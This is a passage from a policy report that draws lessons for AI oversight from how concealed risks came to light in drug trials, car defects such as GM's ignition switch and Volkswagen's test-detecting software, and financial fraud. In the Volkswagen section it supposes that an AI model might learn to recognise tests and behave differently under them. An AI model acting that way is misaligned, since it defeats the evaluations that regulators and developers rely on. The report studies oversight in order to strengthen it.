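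GSK told the FDA in October 2005 that an internal analysis suggested a higher risk of reduced blood flow to the heart, a category that includes heart attacks. In August 2006 it submitted the full analysis of 42 trials, with an estimated increase of 31% (interval 1% to 70%), and a study of insurance records for 33,363 patients that found no increase. The FDA did not tell the public about either until 21 May 2007, the day Nissen and Wolski's article appeared. Andrew von Eschenbach, the FDA's commissioner, defended the delay to Congress, saying that the two studies disagreed, that GSK had pooled its trials in a way that could bias the result, and that frightened patients might stop taking medicine they needed.

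Those are real reasons for caution, and an AI regulator with an ambiguous test result would face the same choice. But the FDA also had trouble reaching decisions. Congress's audit office reported that the FDA had lacked clear criteria for which safety actions to take and when (GAO, 2007).

The law already required GSK to send the FDA safety data on drugs it was selling. In 2012 the company agreed to plead guilty to leaving some of the data on its drug Avandia out of its reports between 2001 and 2007, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. The missing data included some from two studies begun in response to European regulators' concerns about the drug's effects on the heart. The criminal fine over Avandia was $243 million, about 7% of the drug's peak annual sales, though GSK paid another $657 million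 to settle civil claims about how it marketed the drug.

Senate investigators read more than 250,000 pages of documents and concluded that GSK had known of Avandia's possible heart risks for years before the public did, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Baucus, Grassley Release Finance Committee Report on Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010). In *GlaxoSmithKline responds to US Senate Committee on Finance report on Avandia* (2010), GSK rejected any allegation of concealment and called the investigators' account incomplete.

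The warning reached the public eight years after approval. For the last two years and eight months of that period, trial results were on a public website where anyone could have combined them. Publishing the results made the discovery possible, but someone with the skill and inclination still had to do the analysis.

The size of the danger is still uncertain. In 2010, European regulators suspended Avandia and the FDA restricted it. The FDA lifted its restrictions in 2013 after a re-analysis of RECORD. Wallach, Wang and colleagues later obtained individual patient records from 33 trials for *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020). They found clear evidence of more heart failure, with odds 54% higher. The estimated odds of a heart attack were 17% higher, with a confidence interval from 8% lower to 51% higher. Nissen and Wolski had exposed a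 risk that needed investigating, and had said that summary data could not establish its size.

The summaries were also incomplete. Wallach and colleagues could compare patient records with GSK's published summaries for 29 trials, and in 26 of them the records contained more heart attacks than the summaries. American AI laws also require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but readers don't have the underlying records to check them against.

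### Making companies register trials

GSK's register covered only one company. A broader remedy is to announce every trial before it begins, so that outsiders know a result should exist. By early 2008, twelve medical journals had agreed to accept only trials registered in advance, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. A list of the tests an AI developer has run would similarly let outsiders know which results should exist.

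Congress went further in September 2007 with the FDA Amendments Act, which made registration compulsory for most drug trials beyond the earliest stage and required sponsors of many of them to post results, usually within a year of finishing. The act also gave the FDA power to order safety studies of drugs already on sale, which would have helped Avandia's reviewer in 1999.

Compliance has been patchy. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the act and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. But researchers could count these failures from the register, whereas Turner and colleagues had needed freedom-of-information requests and letters to manufacturers to establish that 23 trials were missing.

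### Vioxx: a trial with another purpose

In September 2004, Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib), beginning what *Testimony of Bruce M. Psaty, M.D., Ph.D* (Psaty, 2007) called a crisis of confidence in American medicines. The company had sold Vioxx since 1999 as gentler on the stomach than its rivals. To prove this, it ran the VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis.

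The trial found fewer stomach problems with Vioxx than with naproxen. The article that reported it in November 2000 also listed 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. Because the trial had no placebo group, nobody could tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The FDA discussed the data at a public meeting in February 2001, but the heart findings did not appear on the drug's label until April 2002.

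The answer came from APPROVe, a trial Merck had designed to test whether Vioxx stopped bowel polyps from returning. The 2,586 participants took either Vioxx or a placebo, so naproxen could not explain a difference between the groups. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events occurred in 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug nearly four years after VIGOR's publication. No regulator had ordered a trial to test whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, and Merck might have found out much later if it had not wanted a new use for the drug.

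Lawsuits by patients then brought out internal documents. A July 2000 memo showed that VIGOR had recorded three more heart attacks on Vioxx than the published article counted, for a total of 20 against 4 in the comparison group. The FDA had known about the three additional heart attacks for years. In December 2005 the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, issued a formal expression of concern. The researchers replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance.

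In 2008, Psaty and a colleague, Richard Kronmal, found a more serious problem when they used court documents to examine Merck's trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. By April 2001 the company's own analyses had found significantly more deaths on Vioxx, but Merck had not promptly given those analyses to the FDA, although companies must report safety findings. Litigation established what Merck knew and when, but most of the documents became public after Vioxx had left the market, too late to warn anyone taking it.

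### Ranbaxy: false data and inspections with notice

The FDA's ability to re-analyse raw data is of little use if the company made the data up. Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, did so on a large scale. In 2004 a manager there asked an employee, Dinesh Thakur, to check the data behind its applications to regulators around the world. Thakur's team found invented and altered test results for many products. Senior people learned of the findings but did not correct the problems. Thakur resigned, and in August 2005 he wrote to the FDA.

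American law already made it a crime to lie to the FDA or sell drugs made in breach of manufacturing rules, but the agency lacked evidence. Even with an insider's help, the FDA took three years to block imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs. An American subsidiary of the company pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013, and Ranbaxy paid $500 million. Thakur received more than $48 million under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Four such suits also contributed to GSK's 2012 settlement.

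One reason inspectors had not caught the problem themselves may be that the FDA has long given foreign factories weeks of notice, while it usually arrives unannounced at American ones. A plant with notice can clean its equipment, rewrite its records and coach its staff, so the danger resembles a masked risk.

The FDA tried short-notice and unannounced inspections of drug plants in India from 2014 to 2015. Katherine Eban's book *Bottle of Lies* (2019) reports that the share of inspections with the most serious grade of finding rose by almost 60%. This suggests that surprise helped expose problems, but the inspectors may also have been more determined or chosen more suspicious plants. To isolate the effect of surprise, the agency would have to choose at random which of a group of similar plants received notice.

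In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. It said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though the foreign plants had advance warning. Announced inspections can therefore find many deficiencies, but this comparison doesn't measure how many they miss.

### Reports of side effects

Doctors and patients can also report suspected side effects once a drug is on sale, but most side effects go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not been reported. The median was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. Under-reporting remains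 a major limitation of these systems, according to *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023).

Most drug withdrawals follow reports of harm to individual patients. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examined the best evidence available before each product was withdrawn. For 330 products (71%), that evidence was case reports, which describe what happened to individual patients. Randomised trials were the best evidence for only 27 products, and systematic reviews for 6.

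This 71% is closer to a share of detected dangers than to a detection rate, because the study could not count dangerous drugs that stayed on sale. It also measures the quality of the evidence rather than who raised the alarm, and many case reports come from journals, not official reporting systems. The figure fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the later group contained only 26 products.

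A reporting system can miss nearly all cases of a drug's harm and still reveal the hazard, because a few reports can be enough. Suppose a million people take a drug that destroys the liver of 1 in 10,000, causing 100 cases. If doctors report 6% of them, the regulator receives about six reports. Without the drug, one such case might occur among a million people, and the regulator would most likely receive no reports, so six would be hard to dismiss as coincidence. Even with only 50 cases, the chance that doctors report at least one is about 95%.

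When a harm is already common, a rise in reports may not show that a drug is causing more of it. About a million Americans were using Avandia in 2007, and von Eschenbach illustrated its possible effect with a patient whose yearly risk of a heart attack rose from 2% to 2.6%. Among a million such patients, yearly heart attacks would rise from 20,000 to 26,000. If doctors reported 6% of cases, the regulator would receive 1,560 reports instead of 1,200. But it would see the same increase if the drug were harmless and doctors began reporting 7.8% of cases.

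In practice the signal would probably be weaker still. A doctor whose diabetic patient has a heart attack has no particular reason to blame the pills, since diabetes makes heart attacks likely. In this example, 100 liver failures would be easier to spot than the 6,000 heart attacks the drug would cause. Only a comparison with similar people who did not take the drug can show the excess, which is why Avandia and Vioxx needed trials.

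The same difficulty would affect reports about AI. An agent that shut down a power station would stand out after one report, but a model that made ordinary online fraud 30% more common would be much harder to detect from reports, because its victims would look like other fraud victims.

Another weakness is the delay between reports and action. Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of six years between the first report of a reaction and the drug's first withdrawal, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Reactions to newer drugs were first reported sooner, but this did not lead to faster action.

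### Which mechanism exposed which kind of risk

| Case | Who knew | What the law already required | What brought it out | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants | Companies and the FDA | All relevant trials to the FDA; no duty to publish | Outside researchers using FDA files | More than 11 years from the median approval |
| Avandia | GSK and the FDA had growing evidence | Safety data to the FDA | Outside researchers using results posted after a lawsuit | 8 years from approval |
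| Vioxx | Merck and the FDA had a warning from VIGOR | Safety data to the FDA | A placebo trial run for another purpose; lawsuits exposed the internal record | Nearly 4 years from VIGOR's publication |
| Ranbaxy | Senior people at the company | Truthful data and sound manufacturing | An employee | About a year from internal discovery to the FDA; 3 more to an import ban |

Publishing trial results was best at exposing risks that companies had recorded in trials but withheld from the public. It did not expose Ranbaxy, whose published results were as false as those it filed with regulators. When a company had also deceived the regulator, the evidence came from an employee or from documents that courts and investigators forced the company to produce.

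Until the APPROVe trial, nobody knew whether taking Vioxx for several years was more harmful than taking a placebo, so nobody could have published the answer. That part of the risk was unexamined, and only a new trial could reveal it. Reports of side effects can also uncover unexamined risks if the harm is rare and distinctive enough to make a doctor suspicious. Unannounced inspections are the most promising remedy for factories that follow the rules only when they expect a visit.

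## What exposed concealed defects in cars?

In the United States, carmakers can sell a new model without approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They certify for themselves that it meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA looks for defects once people are driving it. AI developers in California release models in much the same way, so in this respect cars are a closer parallel to AI than medicines are.

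### Firestone and the duty to send early warnings

During the 1990s the treads of some Firestone tyres began peeling off at high speed, mostly on Ford Explorers, and many of the vehicles rolled over. Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, told NHTSA about 21 such failures in July 1998. The agency did not open an investigation until May 2000, after a Houston television station reported on the crashes. By then Ford had begun replacing tyres in Saudi Arabia and other countries, and no American law required it to tell NHTSA about the replacements. Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres that August, and NHTSA eventually linked the failures to 271 deaths.

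Until 2000, NHTSA relied mainly on drivers' complaints and on the service bulletins that manufacturers send to dealers, according to its *Early Warning Reporting Regulations*. Congress concluded that the agency lacked data that might reveal defects sooner, and in November 2000 passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act.

NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023) describes the reports that companies selling at least 5,000 cars a year must file every quarter. The companies list each claim or notice alleging that a defect caused a death or injury, and name the parts involved. They also send copies of most field reports, in which their own staff or representatives describe a failure. For warranty claims, customer complaints and property damage, they send only totals by model and car part.

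The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit after the General Motors recalls, reported that one employee read every complaint drivers sent to NHTSA, about 330 each working day. That employee spent half the day on other duties, which left less than 45 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. About 10% of complaints went on to eight screeners who were more specialised and could propose an investigation to their managers.

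Other staff ran statistical tests on the manufacturers' totals, but they had not consistently worked out what results to expect from cars without defects. If they compared 1,000 combinations of model and part and looked into the 50 with the highest scores, they would have 50 leads even if no car had a defect. The totals were also unreliable. An average car has more than 15,000 components, which manufacturers had to sort into 24 categories with little guidance. Some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" in their field reports and used phrases such as "strange odor". NHTSA had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it, and the head of its defects office told the auditors that it relied on the "honor system".

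### The GM ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling Chevrolet Cobalts and other small cars because a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the ignition switch out of the "run" position. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

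NHTSA had received evidence of the defect for more than a decade. GM had sent it about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the recalled vehicles, and drivers had sent 9,266 complaints. Many were vague or concerned other faults, but some described the problem exactly. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent the agency a copy of a letter to GM. The owner explained that the slightest touch could shut off the car and called this "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one".

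The best evidence came in 2007, when a Wisconsin state trooper investigated a crash that killed two teenagers in a Cobalt whose airbags did not inflate. The trooper found five complaints on NHTSA's own website about Cobalt ignitions turning off on the road, and concluded that the same fault had probably disabled the airbags. GM passed the trooper's report to NHTSA, where neither of the two employees who reviewed it noted this explanation. One attributed the airbag failure to the long delay between the car's first and final impacts.

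A screener proposed an investigation into the airbags that September, citing four deaths. The managers declined in November, partly because they misunderstood when the airbags should inflate, and did not record their reasons. The screener who was supposed to monitor the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in a newer Microsoft Word format, which NHTSA's software could not read. Before the recall, staff reviewed only one of 13 field reports from 2012 and 2013 that may have concerned the switch. NHTSA most clearly failed to meet the last of the four conditions for exposing a hazard, that the recipient be able to act.

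GM also made the pattern harder to see. It filed similar reports about the switch under "engine" in one case and "electrical" in another, and labelled the Wisconsin crash as involving none of the listed parts. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, argued that the categories were too limited to identify the defect anyway. But GM admitted, in a settlement attached to the Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), that a manager had deliberately kept the word "stall" out of a 2005 bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention.

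GM engineer Ray DeGiorgio approved the switch in 2002, although it turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. In April 2006 he authorised a stiffer replacement but kept the old part number. Crashes in which the airbags failed seemed to stop with the 2008 models, and investigators could not understand why, because the records listed the same switch for every car. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that DeGiorgio denied making any change, both in 2009 and later under oath.

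A lawsuit exposed the change. Brooke Melton, 29, died in a Cobalt in Georgia in March 2010, and in October 2012 her parents' lawyer contacted an engineer, Mark Hood. *Florida PE Helps Solve GM Ignition Switch Mystery* (2014), from the professional engineers' society NSPE, reports that Hood found a new switch from a dealer harder to turn than one from a 2005 Cobalt. He collected more switches from scrapyards, took them apart and saw that someone had changed the plunger, which holds the key in position. Slides from Hood's firm, McSwain Engineering (2014), list the torque needed to turn the key as 9.24 newton-centimetres for a 2005 switch and 17.57 for the new one, against GM's minimum of 15.

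Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told the Senate that GM's investigators did not understand that the switch had changed until 2013, and then only because of this comparison. The company took another ten months to recall the Cobalt. GM had hired Valukas, a lawyer, to find out why the recall took so long, and he later represented the company in its settlement with prosecutors. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) accused him of writing a corporate defence that ignored how GM had handled its own death and injury reports.

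GM later admitted more damaging facts. In the spring of 2012, its engineers went to a scrapyard, tested the switches with fish-weighing scales from a bait shop and found that they turned too easily. The next day, one of the engineers reported that this was a probable cause of the airbag failures. GM had to notify NHTSA within five working days of identifying a safety defect, but it took about 20 months. Some GM staff therefore already knew of the danger when the lawsuit exposed the hidden change of part.

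According to the ABA Journal, Melton's parents first settled for $5 million, then reopened the case after documents sent to Congress showed that a GM engineer had ordered the change. In another case, GM settled three months after one of its engineers told the company's lawyers that a car's airbags had failed because its ignition was off. Settlements like these can compensate a family while leaving other drivers unaware of the defect.

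GM paid NHTSA a $35 million penalty for reporting the defect late (NHTSA, 2014) and forfeited $900 million in its settlement with prosecutors. Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a known defect, so prosecutors had to charge GM with concealing facts from a regulator and with wire fraud.

### Honda's missing claims

Death and injury claims should be the most complete part of the early-warning data, since manufacturers must report every one. Honda left out 1,729 of them between 2003 and 2014, according to the Department of Transportation. In January 2015 NHTSA fined Honda $35 million for these omissions, or about $20,000 per missing claim, and another $35 million for missing warranty data.

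NHTSA could have found the gap earlier. In late 2011 or early 2012, two of the agency's employees called Honda because the company's early-warning data did not match the deaths and injuries it had reported in connection with an airbag recall. Honda never gave a full explanation, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company reported the omission itself in October 2014. Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Fines Honda $70M for Lapses in Reporting* (2015) credits a third-party audit with establishing the scale of the omission. In the Daily Herald's *Honda fined $70 million for not reporting death, injury complaints*, Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety pointed out that some of the missing claims concerned Takata airbags, which could burst and spray metal fragments at the driver.

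Comparing two sets of filings from the same company exposed concealed defects in cars and took few resources. AI regulators will be able to make similar comparisons, because the largest developers must report serious incidents to several governments.

NHTSA reviewed the whole system in 2023 and found that accounts of individual incidents had been among the most useful data. Totals of consumer complaints and field reports had been the least useful, and were expensive for companies to produce. The agency proposed that manufacturers send it a list every two months of the possible safety problems they were evaluating internally. Such a list might have alerted it to GM's investigation in 2011. But in 2025 NHTSA announced that it would seek to extend the existing requirements unchanged.

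### Volkswagen: cars that recognised the test

Exhaust emissions are an exception to self-certification. Carmakers need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), based on a laboratory test. The car runs on rollers while a driver follows a fixed, published pattern of speeds. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed this test comfortably.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel exhaust on American roads. Diesels in Europe were emitting far more on the road than in the laboratory. The ICCT expected to show that cars built for stricter American limits did better, and did not suspect fraud. The university's engineers installed portable instruments in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove the cars around California.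 They also took the Passat to Seattle and back.

The engineers reported in May 2014 that on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Yet both cars met the limit when tested on rollers in a California state laboratory. The BMW generally stayed within the limit on the road, except on hilly country routes, so ordinary driving conditions could not easily explain the Volkswagens' results. The engineers had tested only one car of each model and did not claim to know the cause.

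California's Air Resources Board and the EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it offered a recall to update the cars' software. California's engineers tested updated cars in the spring of 2015 and found that emissions on the road were still too high. They then changed the laboratory test by running one part of it repeatedly. Nitrogen oxide emissions climbed as the test went on, and hills or weather could not have caused the increase because the car was on rollers in a laboratory.

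The two agencies also put strong pressure on Volkswagen by refusing to approve its 2016 diesels until the company explained the results. In August 2015 an employee told California officials, against supervisors' instructions, that the cars treated their exhaust differently in the laboratory and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception on 3 September, and the EPA announced it on 18 September.

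The software detected tests using the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test, for example, the car runs on rollers at published speeds and its steering wheel hardly moves. When the readings matched a test, the car ran its emission controls fully. Otherwise it reduced them, and emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including about 480,000 in the United States. Volkswagen later admitted that its engineers had also made existing cars better at recognising tests through software updates that it had presented as improvements. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

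In 1998, makers of truck engines had already settled claims that they used the same trick, reducing emission controls outside the official test. West Virginia University developed portable instruments as a result of that settlement. The EPA still relied mainly on a predictable laboratory test for cars. A week after it announced the Volkswagen case, it told all carmakers that it would add tests under other, undisclosed conditions. Within six weeks, these tests had exposed a second set of illegal software in larger Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesels, which emitted up to nine times the limit.

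The Volkswagen case is the clearest historical example of a masked risk, and it suggests that testers should use realistic conditions and vary them without warning. The comparison with AI has two limits. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software, so there were people who could confess, but an AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone at its developer intending it or noticing. The university's engineers could also get ordinary cars and drive them anywhere without Volkswagen's permission, whereas outsiders have no such access to a model that its developer uses only internally.

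### Cruise's incomplete crash report

Since 2021 a separate NHTSA order has required companies to report individual crashes involving self-driving cars and some driver-assistance systems. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

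Cruise reported the crash promptly, but its early written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. It met several regulators on 3 October and relied on a video to show them what had happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said that it had shown the whole video. The department asked for the complete footage, received it on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

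Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Staff had planned to rely on the video to show the dragging, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

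Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise much more than these payments, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A duty to report had revealed the crash but not its worst part, which came out because a recording existed and two agencies compared what Cruise had told them.

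NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days rather than one to report the most serious crashes, and they don't have to report minor self-driving crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. They can also leave out crashes involving driver assistance if the only sign of severity was that a car needed towing. The changes reduce paperwork, and the extra days may make first reports more accurate. But they also remove reports of some near misses and minor collisions that could reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

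### Kim Gwang-ho and rewards for insiders

In August 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, a quality engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, flew to Washington and gave NHTSA internal documents about engines that could seize or catch fire. He had concluded that Hyundai was mishandling the defect. The company dismissed him that year and accused him of leaking trade secrets.

In November 2020 NHTSA found that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had been too slow to recall 1.6 million vehicles and had given the agency inaccurate information. The companies accepted penalties of up to $210 million, of which they had to pay $81 million in cash. A year later NHTSA awarded Kim $24.3 million, its first such award. This was 30% of the cash payment, the most the law allows.

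Congress had created these rewards in December 2015, in response to cases such as GM's. Employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if their original information leads to penalties above $1 million. If the company has an internal reporting channel that protects them from retaliation, they must generally use it first unless, for example, they reasonably expect retaliation anyway. NHTSA was supposed to issue detailed rules within 18 months but did not finish them until December 2024. Kim therefore took a large risk without knowing how the agency would handle claims, and waited five years for the money.

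### What each source of evidence revealed

Compulsory reports gave NHTSA many examples of Cobalts stalling and airbags failing, but people who examined particular cars connected the two problems sooner. The trooper had one crash to explain and Hood had one client, whereas NHTSA's initial screener had hundreds of complaints to read every day, and GM's choice of categories and words had scattered the relevant ones.

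A lawsuit can fund that kind of close examination and make a company's engineers testify under oath, but it usually needs a victim who can identify the product that caused the harm. People who breathed Volkswagen's exhaust could not have traced their illnesses to particular cars, so the road tests had to come first.

Kim's documents showed what Hyundai knew, which crash reports could not have established. But insiders may stay silent for years. Volkswagen's engineers began designing their software in about 2006, but no employee told American regulators about it until 2015, when the test results had already left the company with few plausible excuses. The outside tests revealed the excess emissions without Volkswagen's help, but proof that the company intended to deceive came from its employees and records.

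## What exposed concealed fraud and risk in finance?

For decades, finance has had most of the mechanisms in the new AI laws. Publicly traded American companies must publish their accounts, pay an outside auditor to check them and answer to the SEC, the federal securities regulator. Large frauds still happen, and enough have come to light for economists to tally who exposed them.

### Who exposed 216 corporate frauds

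In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck and colleagues started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders brought between 1996 and 2004. They kept only suits against American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and removed those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. After further screening, 216 cases remained, including Enron and the telephone company WorldCom.

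The economists then read about 800 news articles per case, looking for whoever had set the scandal in motion. This was often not the person the press had called the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins became famous for warning Enron's chairman, but the economists credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which had raised doubts about the company's accounts earlier. A research assistant and at least one of the economists classified each case independently, and the economists reclassified them all a year later. As a check, they looked at share prices, which fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the date they had picked, as one would expect if investors were learning of the fraud then.

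Short sellers were the hardest to identify because they risk lawsuits for spreading damaging information and have little reason to claim credit. The economists therefore credited short sellers whenever bets against a company were unusually high in the three months before the news broke. This rule raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22.

The company's own managers or board revealed 64 of the 216 frauds. Other people and organisations revealed the remaining 152.

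| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share when larger cases count for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Journalists | 20 | 13% | 23% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| The SEC | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
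| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose jobs include checking company accounts, together exposed 26 frauds, as many as employees did. Industry regulators such as the FDA sometimes came across a financial fraud while looking for something else.

These are shares of detected fraud, and the same economists later estimated that only about a third of fraud is detected. The employees' share is probably too low, since some of the journalists may have had a secret source inside the company.

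### Access and motive

Dyck and colleagues compared all ten groups in the table by their access to inside information and by what they stood to gain. A group was 23 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud if it could make money directly from doing so. The prospect of a better career added 11.5 points, and a lack of inside access subtracted 15. When the analysis gave larger cases more weight, the effect of access was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because outsiders have more to gain from investigating a very large fraud.

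The best evidence on rewards comes from health care. The False Claims Act, under which Dinesh Thakur received a reward in the Ranbaxy case, entitles whistleblowers to 15% to 30% of what the federal government recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees there have an unusually good chance of a reward. They exposed 7 of the 17 health-care frauds (41%), compared with 19 of 135 (14%) for employees in other industries. Seven cases are not many, and health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. But the gap remained when the economists controlled for how heavily an industry is regulated and how many layers of management its companies have.

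Employees mostly lose by speaking up unless they are rewarded. More than a third of those in the study concealed their names. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. George Galatis, an engineer who exposed safety violations at the power company Northeast Utilities, said he wouldn't do it again.

Auditors had little to gain from exposing fraud either. Half of those who did lost the client within about a year, compared with 15% of auditors whose client's fraud was exposed by another outsider. They also did not win significantly more new clients. Auditors depend on fees from the companies they check. Researchers later changed this arrangement in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

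Congress responded to Enron and WorldCom with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of July 2002. The act required listed companies to set up channels for anonymous complaints and strengthened employees' protection against dismissal, but it did not pay them for reporting fraud. Employees revealed 18% of the frauds that ended before the act (21 of 114) and 13% of those that ended after it (5 of 38). The share revealed by auditors, whose duties and legal risks had grown, rose from 6% to 24%.

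Dyck and colleagues conclude that job protection had not made employees more willing to come forward. The evidence for this is thin. Five cases are very few, and employees' share of the frauds revealed would have fallen even if they had revealed as many as before, because auditors were revealing more.

### Thefts from employers

Tips are even more prominent in a much larger set of cases. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers in 143 countries and territories. Tips first exposed 43% of them, internal audits 15% and reviews by management 13%. External audits exposed only 2%, although 83% of the organisations had their accounts audited externally. Just over half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers and suppliers.

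The sample favours some detection methods over others because the association's members supplied the cases, each describing frauds they had personally investigated. An organisation may well call in a fraud examiner after a serious accusation, but may simply dismiss the culprit if its accountant notices a false invoice.

External auditors were also not looking for most of these frauds. They judge whether an organisation's accounts as a whole are materially correct, and the median loss was $104,000, too little to matter in a large company's accounts. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements. The median loss from frauds that external auditors exposed was more than twice the median loss from those exposed by tips.

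Organisations with a formal channel for tips had a median loss of $100,000 and caught the fraud in 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. The channel may explain only part of the difference, because organisations that set one up probably take other precautions too.

### When banks measure their own risk

An AI developer's risk assessment is a forecast, unlike a company's accounts, which describe what has already happened. Banks also forecast their own risk, and regulators use those forecasts to decide how much capital each bank needs. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks usually prefer to hold less of it, so they gain by making their risks look small.

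Banks usually measure the risk of the securities they trade by value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed only rarely over a set period. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $10 million, it expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred. Regulators generally rely on the banks' own figures because the business is too complex for them to repeat the analysis, according to Houben's *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk (Digest Summary)* (2018).

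Anyone who knows a bank's daily losses can check its value-at-risk forecasts by counting how often the losses exceed them. Under the international Basel rules of the time, regulators multiplied value-at-risk by at least 3 to set the required capital, and raised the multiplier to as much as 4 if losses exceeded the forecast too often in a year.

The penalty could be too small to deter a bank from understating its risk. In a simplified example, a bank with a true value-at-risk of $10 million needs $30 million of capital, based on a multiplier of 3. If it reports $7 million, it needs only $21 million. Assuming its daily results follow a bell curve, its losses will exceed the reported figure on about 13 of the year's 250 trading days, when two or three would be normal. That is enough to raise the multiplier to 4, but the bank then needs $28 million, still $2 million less than if it had reported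 accurately. The regulator could also order the bank to correct its model, but only after the violations had accumulated.

In *The strategic underreporting of bank risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) used these violations to test whether banks underreport their risk when they are short of capital. They studied banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013, comparing each bank's equity as a share of its assets in one quarter with its number of violations in the next. In their first draft, they reported that a one-standard-deviation fall in that share led to three times as many violations. In the accepted version, they describe the increase as substantial.

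A bank can report honestly and still have a violation if markets become more volatile than its model predicted. This complicates the study, because a financial crisis both reduces banks' equity and makes markets volatile. Begley and colleagues therefore tried to separate the quality of a bank's model from its incentives. They also used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly, and found further evidence that banks under-reported partly to save capital. Under-reporting was greatest at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress, and they conclude that banks' own measures are "least informative precisely when they matter the most".

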